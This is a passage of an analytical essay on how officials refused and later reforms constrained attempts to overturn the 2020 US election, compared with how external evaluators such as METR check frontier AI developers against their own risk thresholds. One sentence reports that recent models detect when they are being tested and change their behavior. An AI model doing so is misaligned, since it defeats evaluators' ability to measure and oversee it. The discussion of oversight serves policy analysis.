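Almost everyone else advised against it. Cipollone thought Pence lacked the authority, and his colleague Eric Herschmann told Eastman he was "completely crazy". On 5 January Michael Luttig, a prominent conservative former judge for whom Eastman had once worked, wrote publicly that the vice president's only power was to count the votes as the electors had cast them. Pence had reached the same view early on. Jacob testified that Pence's first instinct was that the framers would never have let one person, least of all a candidate on the ballot, decide the election.

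Trump kept pressing Pence. He called him "too honest", and on the night of 5 January he issued a statement claiming they were "in total agreement" that the vice president could act, although Pence had told him the opposite that day. Pence refused again when they spoke on the morning of 6 January, and Trump then had his criticism of Pence put back into his speech. At 2:24 p.m., with rioters inside the Capitol, Trump tweeted that Pence lacked courage. The Secret Service moved Pence a minute later, and the crowd came within 40 feet of him. He stayed in the building and finished the count that night.

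### Troops and members of Congress

Michael Flynn, Trump's former national security adviser, said on television in December that the president could send troops into the disputed states and rerun the election there. The Army's two top leaders replied that the military had no role in deciding an election. On 3 January all ten living former defense secretaries, including two Trump appointees, made the same point in The Washington Post. They warned that officials who used the armed forces to settle an election dispute could face criminal penalties, and they urged the acting defense secretary to cooperate with Biden's team.

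The letter may have strengthened officers' resolve, but its effect is impossible to measure. Trump does not appear to have ordered the military to intervene, so its leaders never had to refuse him as Brazil's commanders said they had refused Bolsonaro.

Members of Congress did have to choose, and many sided with Trump. A few hours after the attack, 139 representatives and eight senators, all Republicans, voted for at least one of the objections to Arizona's and Pennsylvania's electoral votes. The 139 representatives were nearly two-thirds of House Republicans. The Senate rejected the Arizona objection 93 to 6 and the Pennsylvania objection 92 to 7.

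It is hard to say what the 147 Republicans who voted to sustain objections would have done if their votes had mattered. The House had a Democratic majority, so the objections could not succeed, and a member could please Trump's voters without changing the outcome. Some said they only wanted to register concern about how states had changed their rules during the pandemic. But they cast those votes after a mob had tried to stop the count, and a majority of such members would have been a weak check on Trump.

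### Trump's case that he was contesting the result lawfully

Trump maintains that he did what any candidate who believes fraud cost him an election may do. Candidates can sue, ask officials to recheck the results, lobby legislators and urge members of Congress to object, as a few Democrats did in 2005. Some of his lawyers told him that the vice president had the power to act. In his speech on 6 January, he asked the crowd to make their voices heard "peacefully and patriotically". He has also argued that Smith's report is invalid because Smith's appointment was unlawful, according to WHYY's *Special counsel Jack Smith says evidence against Trump was enough to convict*.

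Much of this argument is right. Calling a state legislator isn't a crime, and a president may replace an acting attorney general. The argument is weakest on what Trump asked officials to do. He wanted Raffensperger to produce a particular number of votes, Rosen to declare a finding the Justice Department had not made, and Pence to do something that Eastman admitted would break the law.

It is less certain whether Trump believed his claims. Smith thought Trump knew he had lost, and cited a meeting on 3 January at which Trump said of a national security matter, "We're going to give that to the next guy". A White House aide, Cassidy Hutchinson, recalled him saying in December, "I don't want people to know that we lost." Both remarks suggest that he expected to leave office, but he could have expected that and still believed he had been cheated, as some of his advisers told him every day. The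 officials he approached did not have to settle this, because even a sincere belief in fraud would not have given them the power he wanted them to use.

### Did institutions hold, or a few people?

| Who | What Trump wanted | Answer | What else he would have needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raffensperger | 11,780 more votes in Georgia | No | A new certificate, and at least two more states |
| Shirkey, Chatfield, Bowers | Trump electors named by legislatures | No | Majorities in both chambers, in several states |
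| Republican elector nominees | Unofficial certificates | Mostly yes | Someone with authority to count them |
| Rosen and Donoghue | A statement that the election was corrupt | No | Legislatures or Congress to act on it |
| Pence | Seven states' votes rejected or returned | No | Congress and the courts to let this stand |

Those who credit institutions can point to the last column, since no single official could give Trump the presidency. People in the same job also gave the same answer, which is hard to explain by unusual courage. All of the White House lawyers opposed the plan for Pence, and the assistant attorneys general agreed to resign after one conference call. Shirkey cited Michigan law, Bowers his oath, and Pence the Constitution. Each had a limited job with known rules, so they could truthfully tell the president that they lacked the authority, which was easier than saying they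 were unwilling.

Those who credit individuals can argue that training and oaths were not enough, because some people who had them did not refuse. The Senate had confirmed Clark to a senior post in the same department as Rosen, under the same rules, and he was ready to send the letter. Eastman and Chesebro were trained lawyers, and the 147 members of Congress had all sworn to uphold the Constitution.

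One way to compare the two explanations is to suppose that Pence had agreed and set aside the votes of Arizona and the other six states. Jacob thought Pence would probably lose in court. Even if the judges stayed out of it, Jacob expected him to be in a standoff with both chambers and most of the state legislatures, "with no neutral arbiter available to break the impasse" (quoted in Talking Points Memo's *Day Before Jan. 6, Pence Lawyer Warned Of ‘Standoff’ If VP Caved*).

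If Pence had cooperated, Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic speaker of the House, could have used the House to halt the joint session, which needs both chambers. An analysis on Election Law Blog argues that this would also have blocked the state-by-state vote in the House that Eastman was relying on. That procedure begins only when a completed count shows that nobody has a majority. Trump's and Pence's terms would still have ended on 20 January with the count unfinished. If every official had followed the law from there, Pelosi would have become acting president, because the speaker was next in the line of succession.

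The outcome would have been uncertain if the vice president had blocked Biden's victory. Trump would have spent two weeks telling the country that the move was lawful. At noon on 20 January the Secret Service, the generals and the heads of departments would each have had to decide whose orders to follow, as Ivorian soldiers did when two men claimed the presidency. The result would also have depended on which party controlled the House. If the speaker had been a Republican, there might have been nobody to halt the session, since two-thirds of the party's members were willing to vote for an objection.

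So Pence's refusal probably did not decide who became president, but without it the country would have faced a dangerous two weeks in which many more people had to make the right choice. The institutional explanation seems stronger for 2020, if "institutions" includes how the people in them are chosen. Trump started looking for willing officials late, when people he had picked for other reasons already held most of the important posts. Clark's case suggests that he could have found more such officials if he had started earlier.

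## Fixed end dates, later reforms and penalties since 2020

The officials who refused to help Trump did not also have to remove him, because his term was due to end at noon on 20 January. The Twentieth Amendment, ratified in 1933, starts the successor's term at the same moment, so Trump did not have to do anything to comply.

### What happens at noon if nobody acts

On the morning of 20 January 2021, Trump flew to Florida and did not attend Biden's inauguration. A military aide went with him, carrying the briefcase a president would use to order a nuclear strike. Trump's codes stopped working at noon, so nobody had to ask him to give anything back, and Biden had a second briefcase waiting in Washington. Biden had taken the oath about ten minutes early, but his powers did not begin until noon.

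A US president's term ends on a fixed date even if nobody acts, so delay worked against Trump. If presidents held office until someone removed them, every tied vote and unfinished lawsuit would have kept him in the White House a little longer.

A fixed end date works by changing the position of everyone who takes the president's orders. A general who ignores the outgoing president is insubordinate until noon, when the president becomes a private citizen with no authority to command. Everyone knows the time in advance, so they can all stop obeying at once, much as the citizens in Fearon's model all react to a canceled election.

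The date also has to be hard to move. Gbagbo's term as president of Côte d'Ivoire was due to end in October 2005, but the authorities kept postponing the election because the country was divided, and he stayed for another five years, at first with the UN Security Council's agreement. Trump suggested delaying the 2020 election in a tweet that July. Congress could have delayed it by law, but his term would still have ended on the same day. Changing that day requires a constitutional amendment, which needs the approval of two-thirds of both chambers of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

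Unlike a president's term, an AI developer's authority to run a model has no fixed end date. Unless the law requires approval before release, the model keeps running if an evaluator reports a failure and nobody acts, so the developer benefits from prolonged argument over the result.

### What Congress changed in 2022

The fixed term left the rules for the weeks before 20 January vague, and Trump's allies had exploited that vagueness. In December 2022 Congress passed the Electoral Count Reform Act with votes from both parties.

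The Act limits the vice president to "solely ministerial duties" during the count, like those of a county canvasser. The vice president has no power alone to accept or reject votes, or to settle disputes about them. Legislatures often write down a rule that most people already accepted after someone has tried to break it, so the attempt to change the law did not prove that Pence had such a power, as Trump claimed it did in January 2022. The clause may matter on 6 January 2029, when JD Vance is due to preside as vice president. Vance said in 2024 that in Pence's place he would have told several states to send multiple lists of electors.

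An objection to a state's votes now needs the signatures of a fifth of each chamber (20 senators and 87 representatives), up from one member of each. Only about a dozen senators had announced before the 2021 count that they would object, so the Senate threshold would have prevented both debates, although House Republicans could easily have met theirs. Members may now object only on the grounds that a state did not lawfully certify its electors or that an elector's vote was not "regularly given", for instance because someone had bribed the elector. A general complaint about mail ballots fits neither ground. The threshold would stop symbolic objections, but a party that controlled both chambers and was determined to overturn the result could still do so, because members judge for themselves what the grounds mean and a simple majority in both chambers can uphold an objection.

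Another clause lowers the number of votes needed for a majority if Congress rejects electors because their state did not lawfully appoint them. Under this rule, rejecting all 84 electors from the seven states with rival certificates would have left 454. Trump had 232 of those, so he would have won outright instead of having to rely on the House. The clause settles an old ambiguity and makes a deadlock less likely, but it also increases the reward for throwing out a state's votes.

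So most of the protection has to come earlier, from the certificates. Each governor, or another official whom state law named before election day, must now certify the state's electors at least six days before they meet. Congress has to treat that certificate as conclusive unless a court orders a different one before the meeting. Unofficial certificates like those of December 2020 have no standing. States must appoint electors under laws they passed before election day, so legislatures can't step in afterwards. Congress also repealed an old provision that let a legislature choose the electors if voters had "failed to make a choice", a phrase that a losing party could interpret too broadly.

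A governor could still certify the wrong candidate. Kari Lake, who said she would not have certified Biden's win in Arizona, lost the 2022 race for governor there by about 17,000 votes. If a governor certified the wrong candidate, the Act would let a presidential candidate take a claim under federal law to a panel of three federal judges. The Supreme Court can review their decision directly, and the schedule is meant to end before the electors meet. Claims under state law still go to state courts. The certification deadline is only six days before the electors meet, which leaves very little time for a lawsuit, and the outcome would depend on the judges.

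The Act has been tested only once, in an easy case. On 6 January 2025 Kamala Harris presided over the count of electoral votes that confirmed her own defeat. Nobody objected, and Congress finished in under an hour. Harris had conceded the day after the election, so the new rules have not yet been tested by a candidate who refused to concede.

Congress also changed the rules for the transition support that Emily Murphy had delayed for 16 days. If more than one candidate has not conceded five days after the election, the General Services Administration must support each of them until the winner is clear. A loser can no longer delay the winner's preparations by refusing to concede, though the government may end up paying for a transition that never happens. A concession now has a small legal effect because it ends the loser's claim to this support.

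### County boards that refused

The 2022 Act left county boards to state law, and several boards tested their duty to certify.

In June 2022 the three commissioners of Otero County, New Mexico, all Republicans, refused to certify a primary because they distrusted the voting machines. The state's supreme court ordered them to certify, and two did so within days. The third, Couy Griffin, voted no again and said his vote was "only based on my gut feeling and my own intuition". A judge had sentenced him that day for entering the Capitol grounds on 6 January 2021.

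Two Republican supervisors in Cochise County, Arizona, let the deadline for certifying the November 2022 election pass. If the state had gone ahead without the county's roughly 47,000 votes, their own party would have lost a seat in Congress and the office of state schools superintendent. A judge ordered the board to certify by five o'clock on 1 December, and it did. A grand jury later indicted both supervisors, and one, Peggy Judd, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor in 2024 and received probation and a small fine.

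By August 2024, the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington had counted 35 officials in eight states who had refused to certify results or tried to delay certification since 2020. That is a small number in a country with more than 3,000 counties, and none of the 35 changed a result. But each refusal used up some of the few weeks available for settling disputes.

In August 2024, a Georgia state board with a pro-Trump majority tried to change the duty to certify by requiring county officials to make a "reasonable inquiry" first. Julie Adams, a Republican on Fulton County's board, asked a court to rule that members could use their own judgment. Judge Robert McBurney ruled that October that no member may refuse or abstain "under any circumstance", because members would otherwise act as "investigator, prosecutor, jury, and judge". Georgia's supreme court struck down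 the inquiry rule in June 2025.

### November 2026

The federal government itself tried to intervene in the November 2026 midterm elections. On 15 October the Justice Department sued California, demanding that the state set aside mail ballots from about 20,000 people the department suspected were not citizens. Los Angeles officials looked at 200 of the names and found that nearly 40 per cent of the records indicated the person was born in the United States, and 71 per cent showed no voting history, according to ABC News' *Appeals court declines to step in on Trump administration's California voting case* (2026).

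A federal appeals court voted two to one on 26 October to reject the department's emergency request. The majority, which included a Trump appointee, held that it had no jurisdiction yet and called the emergency at least partly "self-constructed" because the department had sued so late. A trial judge then also refused the request, and the same appeals panel rejected it again on 30 October. Hutzler (2026) reported in *Appeals court again rejects DOJ’s bid to block some California ballots* that the panel found no feasible way to pick out individual ballots "without potentially catastrophic effects on the entire system".

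Judge Patrick Bumatay dissented both times. He called setting the ballots aside "a modest remedy", since an illegal vote counts once officials have mixed it with the others. His concern was reasonable, but if the Los Angeles sample was typical, thousands of the people on the list were citizens, and the department had left almost no time to identify them. The department dropped the case on 6 November, three days after the election, according to News From The States' *Trump’s DOJ ends California suit over suspected noncitizen voters after midterm losses* (2026).

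Before the vote in Alaska, Trump had the Justice Department sue to block certification of the state's US Senate race if the Republican incumbent, Dan Sullivan, lost. A retired teacher also called Dan Sullivan was on the ballot, and Republicans said he was running to confuse voters. A federal judge dismissed the suit on 1 November because there was "no workable plan" for investigating the claims. The department told an appeals court on 19 November that its case was moot, according to ABC News' *DOJ dropping Alaska midterms Senate certification lawsuit, saying case is 'moot'* (2026).

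Alaska certified the result on 23 November, two days early. The Democrat, Mary Peltola, had beaten Senator Sullivan by about 12,000 votes. The other Sullivan received only 4,767, so the senator would have lost even with all of those votes. *Alaska certifies Democratic Senate win, starting clock for next wave of challenges* (Hutzler, 2026) noted that the senator had still not conceded. Federal and state investigators were pursuing claims that Peltola's campaign had recruited the other Sullivan, which the campaign denies. The federal investigation reportedly involved at least 50 FBI agents.

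In Texas, the Potter County Republican Party also failed when it sued to stop the state from certifying its results without a statewide hand count. Matthew Kacsmaryk, a judge appointed by Trump, dismissed the suit on 24 November, according to Raw Story's *Texas GOP crashes and burns* (2026). By then Georgia had certified its results, including a Democrat's election as governor. Tagami's *It's official* (2026) reported that Raffensperger, still secretary of state, signed off on them.

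The last refusals came from Colorado, where Republican canvass board members in Arapahoe, Boulder, Douglas, El Paso, Gunnison and Jefferson counties declined to certify. The result stood because most of the other board members had certified it, and Colorado's secretary of state certified the statewide results on 27 November. Hausmann (2026) wrote in *Local Colorado officials won’t certify midterms, showing denialism’s hold on GOP* that Republicans on Colorado boards had also refused in 2023 and 2024. A Democratic election lawyer founded Democracy Docket, which published her article, but the Republicans' own statements support the main facts.

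David Brown, one of the Boulder County members, said he had no proof of wrongdoing. He objected that the board saw only the results of an audit, in which officials compare a sample of paper ballots with the machines' records, and had to trust the rest of the system. Boulder's Republicans added that the audit covered only races with wide margins, and that "certification implies confidence" (Robinson, 2026, *Republicans In Colorado refuse to certify midterm results*). Asking to audit some close races seems reasonable. But by signing, Brown would have vouched only for the totals, and he could still have published the same criticism.

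The most worrying change since 2020 is in the Justice Department's role. In January 2021 its leaders were ready to resign rather than let Jeffrey Clark send one letter to Georgia. In October 2026 the department went to court to hold up ballots in California and certification in Alaska, and judges, rather than the department's own leaders, had to refuse.

It is hard to say why the 2026 results went through so smoothly. Huseman (2026), in *Election officials prepared for the worst. Trump’s midterm threats never fully materialized*, asked whether to credit the courts, election officials' preparations or a defeat too big to challenge, and cited experts who said the decisive margins had helped. Democrats won the Senate by 56 seats to 44 and took at least 259 House seats, so nobody could have reversed the results by holding up one state. Voting Rights Lab, an advocacy group, put planning by local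 officials first in *Lessons From the 2026 Midterms* (2026), but also thought that wide margins had reduced the pressure on flaws that a closer election could have exposed.

### What happened to the people who tried to overturn 2020

A week after the attack on the Capitol, the House impeached Trump for inciting an insurrection. On 13 February 2021 the Senate voted 57 to 43 to convict, ten votes short of the required two-thirds. Seven Republicans voted with the Democrats. A conviction would have let the Senate bar him from future office by a simple majority. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, called Trump "practically and morally responsible" for the attack but voted to acquit because he thought the Senate could not try a former president. He said the criminal courts could still hold Trump accountable.

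Colorado's supreme court ruled under the Fourteenth Amendment, which bars from office people who swore to support the Constitution and then engaged in insurrection, that Trump could not appear on the state's 2024 ballot. The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Trump v. Anderson* on 4 March 2024. It held that states cannot enforce the ban against candidates for federal office, partly because a candidate might then be eligible in some states and not in others. Five justices also said that enforcing the ban required legislation from Congress. The Court did not decide whether Trump had engaged in insurrection.

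The criminal case lasted longer. On 1 July 2024, in *Trump v. United States*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a former president has absolute immunity for using his core constitutional powers, at least presumptive immunity for other official acts, and no immunity for unofficial acts. The Court held that Trump was absolutely immune for his dealings with the Justice Department, including his threat to replace Rosen with Clark. It allowed prosecutors to try to overcome the presumption of immunity for his pressure on Pence, and left lower courts to decide whether his calls to state officials were official acts.

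Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that presidents who feared prosecution would hesitate to act, and that each new administration might prosecute the last. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that a president who organized a military coup to keep power would now be immune. Roberts called such examples "fear mongering". A president who expects a successor to prosecute him for ordinary decisions has a reason to stay in office, so some immunity should make leaving easier. But the ruling also protects part of an attempt to stay in power, which lowers the penalty term C. A narrower immunity could have covered ordinary decisions and left out attempts to keep power after losing an election.

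Smith removed the Justice Department episode from his indictment and continued with the rest. He dropped the case after Trump won the 2024 election because the department does not prosecute sitting presidents. Georgia had charged Trump and 18 others in 2023. Four of the others pleaded guilty, but an appeals court disqualified the prosecutor, Fani Willis, over her relationship with a lawyer she had hired for the case. Her replacement dropped the remaining charges in November 2025.

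On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump pardoned about 1,500 people over the attack on the Capitol and shortened the sentences of 14 others. Some had beaten police officers. His proclamation said it ended "a grave national injustice". In November 2025 he pardoned 77 more people, among them Giuliani, Eastman, Chesebro, Clark and many of the alternate electors. None of the 77 was facing federal charges, so these pardons were largely symbolic, but they gave future helpers reason to expect a pardon from a president they had helped.

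Some penalties remained in force because no president can cancel them. A jury ordered Giuliani to pay $148 million to two Georgia election workers he had defamed, and New York disbarred him. Fox News paid the voting-machine company Dominion $787.5 million to settle a suit over false claims the network had broadcast. Presidential pardons do not cover state crimes, and cases over the alternate electors continued in Nevada and Wisconsin after the 2025 pardons.

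Some of the people who had contradicted Trump suffered for it. Bowers lost his next primary, in 2022. In April 2025 Trump ordered a federal investigation of Krebs, the election security official he had fired in 2020.

### Stronger checks and a weaker deterrent?

There is a good case that the checks have grown stronger while the deterrent has grown weaker. A vice president now has almost no legal basis for interfering with the count, and courts have ruled against every county board that claimed discretion in the cases above. But a president who tries to stay in office can point to a predecessor who tried, avoided conviction and won it back four years later.

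Others could reply that penalties still deter the people whose help a president would need. County supervisors and private lawyers still risk state charges, ruinous lawsuits or the loss of a career. More than 600 people had received jail or prison terms for the attack on the Capitol before the pardons, and many had already served them. At least some of them would probably not do it again.

This reply works much less well for helpers inside the federal government than for those outside it, because federal officials mainly have to worry about federal crimes, which the president can pardon. A president can also choose these officials, and one who appointed more people like Clark could promise them pardons in advance.

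The checks also depend a good deal on who holds the state offices. Democrats won control of at least five more states' top election offices in November 2026, according to *Democrats dominated elections for the offices that will oversee the 2028 election* (Rakich, 2026). *Georgia’s election board faces a reckoning after Democratic sweep* (Groves, 2026) reported that Democrats there can now change the membership of the board that wrote the "reasonable inquiry" rule. These wins make it less likely that a Republican who loses in 2028 will find officials in those states who are willing to help. They also give that candidate's supporters an easy reason to distrust the count, and they would offer little protection against a Democrat who refused to accept defeat.

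The 2028 election will also differ from 2020 because the Twenty-second Amendment bars Trump from being elected again, so the hope of winning later gives him no personal reason to leave office. His party can still hope to win future elections, and his term ends at noon on 20 January 2029 in any case.

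## How an evaluation of an AI developer differs from a count of votes

When Trump asked Georgia's secretary of state to find 11,780 votes, he based that number on the official result. He thought the count was wrong, but he knew the totals, and so did every judge, governor and general who might have had to choose between two people claiming to be president.

A failed evaluation of an AI developer may not produce a result as clear as a vote total. Nobody sets a date for the result, and the people who would have to act on a failure may hear about it late or only in part. If they cannot tell whether a developer has failed, it is hard for them to act together against it when it refuses to stop.

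### From a threat to a verdict

Evaluators of frontier models (the most capable ones) usually start from a threat, a way a model could do serious harm. They then choose tests that should show whether the model has the abilities the threat requires. The company sets a threshold, a level of ability or risk at which it has promised to add safeguards, issue a warning or stop. Finally, someone has to judge whether the test results, taken together, put the model over the threshold.

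Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 was 186 pages long and covered four threats, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). One of them, automated R&D, is the danger that AI takes over research and development, including building its successors. METR (2026), a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, had reviewed the automated R&D part of Anthropic's previous report, from February, and disagreed with the company at several stages.

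METR thought Anthropic had described the threat too narrowly, because AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR also objected that the survey Anthropic had relied on, about how people used the model, had too small a sample and too coarse questions, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low based on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion partly because its own later tests indicated that the model could not do the research in key fields.

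When Georgia's hand count turned up missing ballots, workers could add them to the total. METR had to weigh a flawed survey against other kinds of evidence, with no rule for how much each should count.

By August the tests had become less useful. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best ones had saturated, meaning that models did so well on them that the scores could no longer separate a strong model from a much stronger one. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated R&D as low, but with less confidence. It also revised an earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons for the worse, after finding a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its safety filters. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that recent models can also detect when someone is testing them and change their behavior.

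### Thresholds that companies write for themselves

| | Vote count | Evaluation of a frontier model in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fixed in advance | The law says before election day how a candidate wins | Usually the company's own threshold, which it can revise |
| Result that others can recheck | Officials can count paper ballots again | Only partly, since much of the evidence is confidential |
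| Access that does not depend on the loser | Public officials hold the ballots | The company mostly decides who sees what |
| Duty to publish | Officials have to announce the totals | Mostly contracts and company promises |
| Many independent counters | Thousands of local offices, with observers from both parties | A handful of organizations |

In 2020, judges were generally unreceptive to a candidate who wanted to change the rules after the vote, but an AI company can usually change its threshold at any time. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way, the lab will modify the threshold or otherwise ignore it. Mowshowitz also expects labs to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed a threshold even if it is technically below it. This second expectation is somewhat reassuring, but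 in both cases the company decides when its own rule applies.

Some revisions to a threshold would be honest, because one set two years ago may measure the wrong thing. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, calls the science of how people might lose control of AI "nascent". In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she adds that companies' safety claims are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove properly. Vague claims also make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is correcting a bad threshold or making excuses for crossing a good one.

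Evaluation results are difficult to recheck, even for people who have the data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) summarizes METR's November 2026 estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. In METR's main analysis, scores on a combined set of benchmarks rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks produced estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Two honest teams with the same scores could therefore publish very different results, whereas their counts of the same box of ballots should differ by a few votes at most.

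Evaluations are also slow compared with how quickly companies release models. METR judged that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed one of the company's thresholds, but it made that judgment 113 days after that date, and Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 in the meantime. By comparison, Georgia needed 17 days in 2020 to count five million votes, count them again by hand and certify the winner.

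### Evaluators inside the company

Election officials do not need a candidate's permission to open a ballot box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments of AI developers rely on public information. Developers that share private information usually do so under custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

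Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits. They put best practice as of January 2026 at the lowest level, where auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and nobody yet has the technical means to do that.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access much like an employee's, are meant to improve on testing a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why such testing is not enough. A company may already have used the model internally for months, and some of the worst failures could happen then. A 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face arose long before outside testers usually see a model. Apollo Research sells monitoring and evaluation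 services, so it has an interest in this argument, but the reasoning seems sound.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started work on these terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees use Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to remove certain sensitive details. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

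OpenAI followed in mid-November with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each assessor has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. Gyges also questions METR's independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a shared research center that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably force METR to step aside.

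METR does lack a bank examiner's authority, since Anthropic could end METR's access but a bank cannot dismiss its examiner. The social ties are also a fair worry, though METR did publish a conclusion that Anthropic presumably didn't welcome. METR also said that the risk was low, so the disagreement did Anthropic very little harm, and nobody knows how either side would behave if a finding threatened an important product.

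### What evaluators may publish

The terms have changed a lot since METR's earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic could then block the whole review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much deeper access. METR saw scores for unreleased models and internal training figures, and had access to researchers who could explain them. It did not ask to try the models itself and was not given the chance. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR had the right to disclose these redactions, and it included a table of the important evidence it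 could and could not discuss.

Anthropic removed nothing from the earlier review, over which it had a full veto, but removed a lot from the later assessment. The most likely reason is that the earlier review used only Anthropic's own risk report, while the later one contained many company secrets. If so, evaluators with better access will often face heavier redactions, and readers will have to take more on trust.

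Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. The second reason is also a safety argument, since few people who worry about a race between labs would want to speed it up. Still, the company being evaluated decided which evidence was too dangerous to show. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the public a redacted version and giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator.

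Cotra would publish as much of the evidence as possible, because readers otherwise cannot tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. That aim seems right. Anyone can examine the reasoning of a judge who rejected one of Trump's lawsuits, but a reader of METR's assessment has to trust METR's judgment about the hidden evidence.

Without METR, the public would have learned less about Anthropic's own doubts. The company said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." The public statement left out this important doubt, though it was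 not false.

### The UK institute's seventeen days

The British government's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, had tested leading models before their release, but only because the companies agreed. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), citing Politico, reported that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them. A senior official explained that "they're American companies". The stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners.

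*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request covered Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. Anthropic had already withheld an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, from the institute and appeared to comply with the new request as well.

The Trump administration then changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried a report dated 11 October, 17 days after Politico's article, that American developers could again share models with the institute before release.

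The institute lost access to the models although no one had complained about its work. Testing at home first is a defensible policy, especially for models that can find security flaws. But the institute had never had a right to the models, so the White House needed only to ask two companies to withhold them. A month later, the Justice Department wanted California to set ballots aside, but it had to persuade a court, and it failed.

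*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that only the European Union, among the twenty jurisdictions studied, legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Almost none of the evaluation bodies it identified can act on a bad result. The sample leaves out the United States and China, where companies build most of the strongest models.

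There are also few evaluators that could replace one that loses access. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a mistake in its methods or a loss of independence could affect judgments about both companies. More evaluators would help, although disagreements between them could confuse the public, as Morrison and colleagues found with election observers.

### A model just over the line

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) documents a dispute over whether a threshold had been crossed. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's own leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description than "below two".

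In a harder hypothetical case, a developer has promised to halt a training run if AI makes its research at least twice as fast. An evaluator's best estimate is 2.1 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 2.8, slightly narrower than the interval in METR's main analysis. If the errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 63 per cent chance that the true figure is above two.

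The evaluator can say that the model has probably crossed the line. The developer can reply that there is more than one chance in three that it has not, and that another reasonable analysis would put the figure well below two. It can also point out that nobody has been hurt and that the evaluator itself considers the present risk low. The evaluator can answer that an early warning should come while the risk is still low. Both sides would be telling the truth, so a journalist who quoted them both would leave readers unable to tell whether the developer had failed.

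The answer depends on how sure someone has to be, and on who has to prove it.

| Rule | The developer must stop if the estimate is at least |
|---|---|
| The evaluator must be 95 per cent sure that the speed-up is above two | 2.53 |
| The best estimate decides | 2.00 |
| The developer must be 95 per cent sure that it is below two | 1.58 |

With an estimate of 2.1, the developer passes under the first rule and fails under the other two. If nobody chose a rule before the test, each side can pick the rule that favors it.

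Elections avoid this argument by treating the final certified total as exact. Counting five million ballots involves some errors, but a lead of one vote still wins. A regulator could similarly announce in advance that the evaluator's best estimate decides the result, even if it is only slightly over the threshold. Some developers would then have to stop because of a measurement error. A developer could reasonably call that unfair, but it would know that it had failed.

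### Auditors and drug regulators use judgment too

A defender of AI evaluations could say that comparing them with vote counts sets too high a bar. Auditors judge whether a company's accounts are fair, and drug regulators judge whether a medicine's benefits outweigh its side effects. Neither can prove the answer the way a recount can, but companies still have to comply.

The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, had authorized more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI by early 2025, Rost reports. Its reviewers decide whether a manufacturer's evidence of safety and effectiveness is good enough. If a device later proves dangerous, the agency can issue a recall, require new labels or withdraw its authorization.

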